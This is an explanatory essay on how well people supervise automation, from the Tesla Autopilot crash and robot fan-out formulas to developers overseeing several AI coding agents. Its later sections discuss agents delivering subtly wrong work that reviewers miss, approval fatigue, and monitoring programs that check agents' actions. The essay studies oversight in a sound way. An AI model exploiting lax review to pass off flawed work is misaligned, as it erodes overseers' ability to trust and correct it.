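On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on was following another car on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Near an exit, it steered left out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the highway and the ramp. It no longer had a car ahead of it, so it sped up towards its set speed of 75 mph. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died.

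NTSB investigators found that a game had been active on the driver's phone and concluded that it had probably distracted him. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and he neither braked nor steered away. He had previously complained that Autopilot steered towards that same barrier, so he seems to have known about the failure and where to expect it. This makes the crash a poor example of a driver simply believing that his car was perfect.

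The system steered the car out of its lane, gave no collision warning and did not brake. It measured only the force on the steering wheel, so the driver could keep using Autopilot while distracted. Its last reminder to hold the wheel came more than 15 minutes before the crash. The condition of the road also contributed, because nobody had replaced the crash cushion in front of the barrier after an earlier collision.

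The board blamed the system's steering and the driver's distraction and overreliance. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor, which it believed had encouraged his complacency. The evidence for complacency is better here than for the *Royal Majesty*, because the phone and car recorded some of his behaviour, not just the outcome. This partly answers Flach's objection about circular reasoning. But the records could not show exactly where he was looking in the last six seconds, or whether he would have reacted in time without the game.

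### Rules and investigations in late 2026

Tesla's instructions still require drivers to pay full attention when they use Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. But in December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that a new version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most US states ban texting at the wheel even if the software allows it, and some, including Massachusetts since 2020, ban drivers from holding a phone at all.

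Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's driver monitoring. The recall evidently did not stop all misuse. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, playing games and watching television while the car drives.

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to act, citing 43 videos, collected by NBC News, of drivers asleep in moving Teslas. He also asked whether the driver monitoring still works when a driver covers the camera or wears sunglasses or a hat. The videos show that people can get past the monitoring, but not how often they do, because people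 rarely post videos of trips on which the driver paid attention.

NHTSA also had two large investigations of Full Self-Driving. According to 凤凰网's *大量特斯拉车主开着FSD在路上睡觉 美众议员致信交通部要求制止* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, one covers about 2.9 million cars and began in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. The other covers about 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system detects obstacles and warns drivers in time when visibility is poor. The agency upgraded it in March 2026. Both investigations are mainly about what the car does, but a late warning in fog is most dangerous to a driver who relies on it because she is looking at something else.

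According to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, European authorities have approved Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, which makes it hard for outside researchers to judge the evidence on driver monitoring.

Crash reports are not much easier to use. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings in which Tesla's automation was reportedly on, but parts of the records were blacked out. Even if a record confirms that the system was on, it doesn't show that the driver missed a failure. In a fatal crash in Texas, federal investigators found that the driver overrode the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). NHTSA is also investigating that crash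 (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A driver who presses the wrong pedal and one who is playing a game can end up in the same crash statistics, so researchers need records of what drivers were doing as well as whether the automation was on.

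## How many machines one person can supervise

Designers of robots and drones often want one person to supervise several machines. Since the early 2000s, they have used two measurements to estimate how many one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person takes to deal with a machine each time it needs attention, including time spent working out what is wrong.

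Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. With $NT$ for neglect time and $IT$ for interaction time, their formula is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a drone inspects buildings by itself for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of help from an operator. Each drone takes three minutes of her time in every 15, so she can supervise five, helping one while the other four work.

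If checking each drone's work carefully doubles the interaction time to six minutes, the number of drones she can supervise falls to three. An operator who skips the checks will therefore seem able to supervise more drones, unless her hasty fixes make them need help again sooner.

A higher fan-out is not always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that you can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing it down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tried this with simulated robots searching a maze. Cutting the speed of one kind of robot to a fifth raised the average number moving at once from 1.6 to 4.4. Multiplying the number moving by their speed suggests that the robots together covered about half as much ground.

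Olsen and Wood also tested the formula by giving groups of eight people 18 robots each and varying how well the robots could get around obstacles.

| Type of robot | Robots moving at once, many obstacles | Robots moving at once, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The researchers couldn't time people's thinking, so they calculated the interaction time from these numbers. All the robots had the same controls, so the interaction time should have been the same for each type. It was roughly the same until a smaller screen forced people to scroll around the maze.

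In the speed test, the calculated interaction time was longer when more robots were moving. This makes sense, because someone with many robots has to choose which to help next and then work out what that robot was doing. Each added robot can therefore make the others take longer to deal with, which the simple formula leaves out.

### Waiting for attention

The simple formula also assumes that the machines take turns. In practice two drones may need help at once, and one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time, $WT$:

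$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each inspection drone waits one minute for attention, the number one operator can supervise falls from five to four. Each drone then spends four minutes of every 16 waiting or getting help, so on average one of the four is out of action. The operator is busy for only 12 of the 16 minutes. She could take on a fifth drone, but the drones would spend more of their time waiting. Cummings and Mitchell say their formula gives an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not a prediction.

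The wait is not a fixed number either, because it grows with the number of drones. If they need help at random moments and some problems take longer to fix than others, a standard queueing calculation gives these averages:

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 min | 3.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 min | 3.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 min | 2.8 |

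The formula gives a maximum of three drones per person once it includes the wait that the drones themselves cause. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four drones would keep a person busy for almost that much of the time.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) used the same kind of arithmetic for robots learning manual tasks and estimated that ten of them would take between 9 and 31% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Spare time doesn't guarantee attention either, since the bored drone operators described earlier had very little to do and were distracted for almost half the session.

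### Machines that do not ask for help

Most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment happened because people had not noticed a problem. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. The researchers divided the waiting into three kinds:

| Why the drone was waiting | Average |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out a solution and entering it | 82 s |
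| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 s |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 s |

Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the waiting in an easier session and 72% in a harder one. Including all the waits lowered the calculated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The smallest drop was in the most automated version, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

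One aid meant to reduce operators' workload seems to have backfired. The computer warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

The figure for unnoticed problems is approximate. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator was doing nothing while a drone needed help, but the operator might have seen the problem and been thinking about it. They would also have missed cases where the operator overlooked one drone because she was absorbed in another. Only three people used each version of the computer support. Everyone supervised four drones, so the capacities were calculated rather than tested with larger fleets.

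Still, the researchers could measure these waits only because they knew when each problem began, and at work often nobody knows that. A drone that stops when it loses its GPS signal is easy to time. One that carries on and photographs the wrong wall looks much like a drone doing its job, so its neglect time seems to continue until somebody checks.

Suppose each inspection drone still fails every 12 minutes on average, but only half of the failures set off an alert. An operator who responds only to alerts gets one from each drone every 24 minutes on average. With three minutes per intervention, the simple formula puts her capacity at nine drones instead of five, but only because she is missing half of the failures.

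To catch silent failures, a drone operator might spend 30 seconds checking each drone every three minutes while it works. This takes two more minutes of her attention in each 15-minute cycle, for a total of five minutes per drone, so she can supervise only three. Her capacity is therefore nine drones or three, depending on how much she checks. If her employer sees her coping easily with five and adds four more, she loses the time she could have used to find silent failures.

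As with the gauges, people who check less see fewer failures and so have less reason to check. Complacency makes the neglect time look longer, which seems to justify giving the operator more machines.

Some studies of robot teams exclude silent failures by design. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a system that decides which operator should help a robot in trouble. The paper measures how long a failure lasts from the moment an operator is told about it. That is reasonable for comparing ways of assigning known failures to operators, but it can't show how many machines one person could supervise without missing a failure.

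Measured neglect time can also be misleading when people are attentive. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving a robot alone in the maze until it stopped making progress. People using the robots never left them alone for that long, because they either saw dead ends coming and stepped in early or didn't trust the robots to sort out small problems. Neglect time therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the machine.

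### Experiments with larger fleets

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared a calculated limit on how many drones one person can supervise with what happened when people supervised fleets of different sizes. Each simulated drone needed help about every 263 seconds, and interventions averaged about 25 seconds, which gave a limit of 10.6 drones. Six experienced pilots then supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each, using a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional city.

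The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
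| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Most of the drop in the pilots' awareness came between five and ten drones, below the calculated limit, while they inspected nearly twice as much. Someone who judged the pilots by their output would have assigned them 15 drones. With five drones, the pilots often stepped in to improve the plan, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts, which is how the operator in the earlier example comes to miss silent failures.

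Six pilots are too few for precise estimates, and the questions probably got harder as the fleet grew, because more drones could have stopped at once. Output per drone may have fallen with 15 drones because the fleet was running out of work, rather than because of the pilots, since it had already covered about 90% of the 532 points to inspect. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 drones as an upper bound and consider five to ten more practical.

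*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones flying across a map. In each clip, one drone vanished without any alert. Their only task while watching was to notice this and report the drone's colour. They rated their workload after every clip.

Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy. For a swarm of a given size, people were less accurate if the number had just risen by eight or more than if it had stayed the same, and more accurate if it had fallen by that much. A supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's eight drones might therefore miss more at first than she usually would with the same total.

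Workload ratings followed a different pattern. After a small increase in the number of drones, people rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed, and after a small decrease they rated it the same or higher. Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases let people adapt gradually, while people still feel the effort of watching a larger swarm after the swarm shrinks. A simpler explanation is that people adjusted their last rating too little. Someone who had just rated the workload for eight drones as 3 might also rate it as 3 for ten.

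Participants knew that a drone would vanish in every clip, so the study measured how well people can track a swarm when they expect a failure. It does not show how often they would look if failures were rare. In the three-display study described earlier, Foroughi and colleagues found that people divided their gaze about equally among the displays. Someone who did the same with 15 drones would look at each one less than 7% of the time.

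People can direct far larger fleets if they don't have to attend to each machine. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a 2021 US military field exercise in which one commander directed a swarm of ground robots and drones. The commander could order a group to survey a building and let software choose which robots to send. Drones with low batteries could swap out automatically. The paper concludes that one person can supervise 100 such robots.

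An algorithm that estimated workload, partly from sensor recordings, classed the commander as overloaded in only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, but these came from just two trained commanders. In the formula, six groups of robots, each following one order, are closer to six machines than to a hundred. A commander can also lose several robots and still complete the mission, so success doesn't show that she noticed which ones had failed. Missing a failure may not matter when the robots are interchangeable, but it would matter a great deal if each one carried passengers.

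### Some vehicles are harder to watch

Capacity also depends on the kind of machine a person is watching. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor either a self-driving car or a drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Hazards could come from eight positions around the car and 14 around the drone, including above and below.

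People rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. They watched only one vehicle at a time, so the experiment can't show how many one person could supervise. But if a drone's situation takes longer to understand than a car's, its interaction time will be longer and one person will be able to supervise fewer drones.

In some trials, participants wore a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard. With the drone, their average awareness score rose from 16.0 with screens alone to 21.5 with screens and the vest. Workload did not differ significantly, though the study had little power to detect a small increase. Participants rated their own awareness, so the scores don't establish that they detected more hazards.

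Because the simulation controlled the hazards, the vest's warnings were always based on their true locations. With a real vehicle, the warnings would depend on the vehicle's sensors. If the sensors missed an approaching drone, the vest would give no warning, and a supervisor who had come to rely on it might assume nothing was there.

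## Supervising several AI agents at work

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what breaks. Many software developers now run several at once, which makes their job a little like the drone operator's. But an agent delivers finished work, which can look just as finished when it is wrong.

### One researcher and dozens of agents

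In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians had long wanted a proof that a computer could check step by step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its agents worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for such proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician working on his own version, congratulated the company in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

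*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one researcher who directed dozens of agents. Reading the agents' output at 40 lines a minute would have taken the researcher about 5,400 hours. Nobody had to read it all, because the proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a gap. A person still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is Fermat's, but that only requires reading one statement and its definitions.

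The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Lean could not detect this, because the proofs they had finished could still be correct. The team solved the problem by moving the agents to a platform with a shared map of which statements depended on which, where any agent could see which ones still needed proof.

In November, Anthropic had 1,000 agents reproduce the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. Their head start included 47 results from the September proof and a list of 60 statements to prove. Software did most of the supervising. Lean checked the proofs, one program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' actions separately.

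The case shows how much work one person can direct when a computer does nearly all the checking. Few jobs can be checked this way. Tests for ordinary software cover only some of what can go wrong, and business reports usually have no tests.

### How developers keep track of their agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation within Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Most worked with two to four at a time, most commonly three. They usually started another agent because they were waiting for the first one to finish. Unlike the bored drone operators described earlier, who turned to phones and books, these developers filled their idle time with more work to supervise. One developer, who ran five or six agents, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

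The developers often discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer or had stopped at an error. These two events most needed a quick response, but the developers missed them most reliably. One person missed alerts when absorbed in a single session. Another returned to an agent and could not remember, or even find, the instructions they had given it. Ten of the 14 kept every session in view, but sometimes in windows so small that they could easily miss details.

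These lapses resemble the unnoticed problems that caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. They waste time, but an agent that has stopped to ask a question isn't doing anything wrong while it waits.

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run at the same time, summarises what each agent has done, and flags agents that have finished, got stuck or asked a question. Sixteen other developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried it on small apps. Each had up to 20 minutes to complete six tasks with the tool and up to 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it.

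| Average | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent, self-rated (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

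The tool raised throughput by 63%. The last two differences were not significant, though 16 people may have been too few to detect a modest improvement.

Long and colleagues did not measure missed errors. Participants did not have to review the code, and the researchers checked only that each task reported as complete matched a real change in the code. A developer who quickly accepted six subtly flawed solutions could therefore have scored higher than one who spent ten minutes finding the flaw in the first solution.

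The tool may not have helped people check the agents' work, and may even have discouraged checking. When the researchers asked which setup made the work easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it. One participant noticed a tendency to keep moving forward and inspect less deeply. Others said that working out for themselves what each agent was doing had been tedious but had kept them familiar with the work. A few interview remarks can't establish that people missed more errors, but they suggest how a supervisor could run more agents while knowing less about each.

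The cause of the gain in speed is also unclear. Before using the tool, people watched a five-minute video that also introduced a general method for supervising agents, and this advice alone may have helped. Of the eight people who used the tool first, six said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, which would make the tool's benefit look smaller than it was.

### Seven months of code reviews

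Agents also send their work to people who did not ask for it. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, anyone can propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, and someone on the project decides whether to accept it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests that coding agents had written. Each of the 400 reviewers had done at least ten such reviews during about seven months of 2025.

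Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Comparing the first and second halves of each reviewer's record gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The two results are consistent, because a steady trend produces a larger difference between its ends than between its halves. Among the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

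In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose, so reviewers did not simply become more lenient towards all code.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people start approving by reflex after a run of good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. They think the fall in comments shows that reviewers inspected the code less closely.

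That argument treats comments as a measure of effort, but reviewers usually comment on a line because something about it needs fixing. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more of it and comment less, even if they read every line. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They found that pull requests stayed about the same size, but good and bad code can be equally long.

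Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is a better argument against improving code as the explanation. In separate models for each reviewer, more experience went with more approvals for 65% of people, and a later date did for 46%. But experience and date always increase together for any one person, and the median reviewer had done only 17 reviews, so their effects are very hard to separate.

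The role of workload is even less certain. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, and Yu and colleagues inferred that reviewers had a growing backlog. They did not vary anyone's workload or measure what else the reviewers had to do. The wait might also have grown because the agents started submitting more of their work while people were asleep.

The records do not establish complacency under Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, because they contain neither a standard for how closely to review nor a count of missed defects. Some reviewers may have been too suspicious at first. In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests about seven percentage points less often than people's. If that gap came from distrust of a new technology, part of the later rise could reflect sceptical reviewers becoming what Moray calls eutactic, meaning that they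 check about as much as they should.

### A survey about "brain fry"

In January 2026, Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about using and overseeing AI. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues reported the results and linked the fatigue they call brain fry to more errors. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users surveyed said they had experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Because the question specified the cause, respondents had to judge why they were fatigued as well as whether they were.

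The survey also asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that AI tools had increased their productivity. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives the averages by the number of tools they used at the same time:

| Tools in use | Agreement that AI had raised productivity |
|---|---|
| One | 3.3 |
| Two | 3.8 |
| Three | 4.1 |
| Four or more | 3.7 |

Average productivity was highest among people using three tools, but summaries describe the drop after that differently. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that productivity "plummeted" among people with four or more, but their average was almost the same as for people with two tools and higher than for people with one.

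The survey also compared different people, so it can't show that giving someone a fourth tool would make them less productive. Someone may use four tools because the job is unusually complicated, or because none of the first three worked well. We can't tell from the number of tools how many agents a person supervised, since a developer can run 20 agents with one tool and an office worker may use four chatbots without supervising any agents.

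iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026) reports that people with brain fry made 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones. Major errors here means mistakes that affect safety or change outcomes, according to The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, which draws on an interview with one of the survey's authors. All of these figures come from the workers' own accounts. People can report only the errors they know about, so the survey leaves out the ones that nobody noticed, which matter most for complacency.

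### From gauges to agents

A supervisor has to divide her time among agents, much as people had to divide theirs between the steering and the gauges. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Agents spend much of their time on tasks other than writing code, so suppose each one delivers 300 lines every 20 minutes, and a developer reads 30 lines a minute. She can just keep up with two agents if she does nothing else. With three, she ends an eight-hour day with four hours of reading left, unless she skims or stops an agent.

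As on the task battery, people may never learn what they missed. An error in an agent's code may stay hidden for months, and until someone finds it, the reviewer will remember the approval as a success.

Timing matters much less with agents than with gauges. A gauge fault disappears after ten seconds, but a developer who is busy with one agent can still review another's code tomorrow. However, an agent can delete a file or send money before anyone has looked. If other agents build on faulty work before it is reviewed, somebody may also have to redo all of it.

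The largest difference between watching gauges and supervising agents is that an agent's work is harder to check. People with only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure. Supervising only one agent probably wouldn't have the same effect, because the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had only one and fixed just 39% of its silent defects. Multitasking can make the problem worse, but much of the difficulty would remain without it.

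Unlike the gauge monitor, agents also interrupt their supervisors for permission. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also cite evidence that experienced developers use shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts can miss errors if the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the faulty code.

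To find out how much multitasking adds, an experimenter would have to set the number of agents each person supervises, plant silent defects in the agents' work and count how many the person misses. None of the three main studies above did this. Long and colleagues let participants choose how many agents to run, Yu and colleagues' records don't show how many tasks a reviewer was handling at once, and the survey counted tools.

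The experiment would also need a group that reviews the same amount of work in the same total time, but from one agent at a time. Otherwise, it could not distinguish the harm of switching between agents from the harm of having more to read. If people with one agent fix 39% of the defects and people with several fix 25%, the experiment would need about 170 attempts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

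### Proposed remedies

Running fewer agents is the simplest remedy, but the case for it is mostly indirect. It leaves more time for each piece of work, and the pilots in the *FleetScape* experiment knew less about their drones when they had ten than when they had five. The survey's three-tool peak is weak support, for the reasons above. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed had mostly settled on two to four agents on their own, but people who rarely discover their errors could settle on too many.

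Sometimes adding another agent brings no benefit. Long and colleagues give an example with five programming tasks, two of which had to wait for others to finish. A fourth agent would not have reduced the number of rounds of work, so the developer kept three.

The evidence for alerts is better, but only for some failures. With ParallelPilot's dashboard, people rated themselves much more aware of agents that had stopped or needed an answer. The dashboard had no alert for an agent that finished the wrong thing, which would require a way to detect the error. People also stop responding when alerts are too frequent or usually false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an industry report in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said 83% were false.

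Conklin and colleagues propose filtering such alerts by how busy the person is, in a design for a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network. When the vessel's instruments suggest that the crew is busy, the system would handle more of the minor alerts itself and show the sailor only the most serious. This is a form of adaptive task allocation, triggered by the situation instead of by brain activity or performance. They have not tested the design on people, and they only hypothesise its main premise, which is that these instrument readings predict how well someone reviews alerts. Because a busy sailor might start approving whatever the system shows her, they would also have her review a sample of the alerts it had handled.

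Batching means doing AI work, or reviewing it, only at set times of day. Rogelberg reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend it after an eight-month study of a technology company where AI had intensified people's work. They based this advice on what they observed, not on a trial. Batching should suit reviewing agents' work better than monitoring gauges because most reviews can wait, and it would spare people some switching between tasks. It is unclear whether it would also help them catch more errors. Interruptions did not increase omission errors in the prescribing experiment, though resuming the task was easy there.

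A second agent can review the first one's work before a person sees it. Suppose the second agent catches 70% of silent defects and the person catches 39% of the rest. Together they catch about 82%. If the person relaxes because an agent has already checked the code, and catches only 10% of what is left, the total is still 73%, compared with the 39% she would catch alone. Similarly, students in Berlin missed more of a good alarm's failures but still did better with the alarm than without it.

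The most important number here, the 70%, is made up, though. Two agents built on the same model may overlook the same things, in which case the second would catch few of the hardest-to-find defects. The Fermat project is not good evidence for this remedy, because Lean checked the mathematics by fixed rules, and the programs that watched the agents were meant to keep them within safe limits, not to find mistakes in the proofs.

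Other proposals aim to keep the reviewer attentive. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotation, along with training reviewers to recognise fatigue and making them stop and think at important points. Neither group tested its suggestions. Rotation might prevent habituation, but a new reviewer knows less about the project and about the mistakes its agents tend to make.

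An employer could also plant known defects in agents' code and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The earlier experiments in which people experienced an aid's failures in training, or saw their own results, give this some indirect support. Planting defects would also let the employer measure the reviewers' detection rate. However, reviewers would lose time they could spend on real defects, and someone would have to make sure every planted defect is removed.
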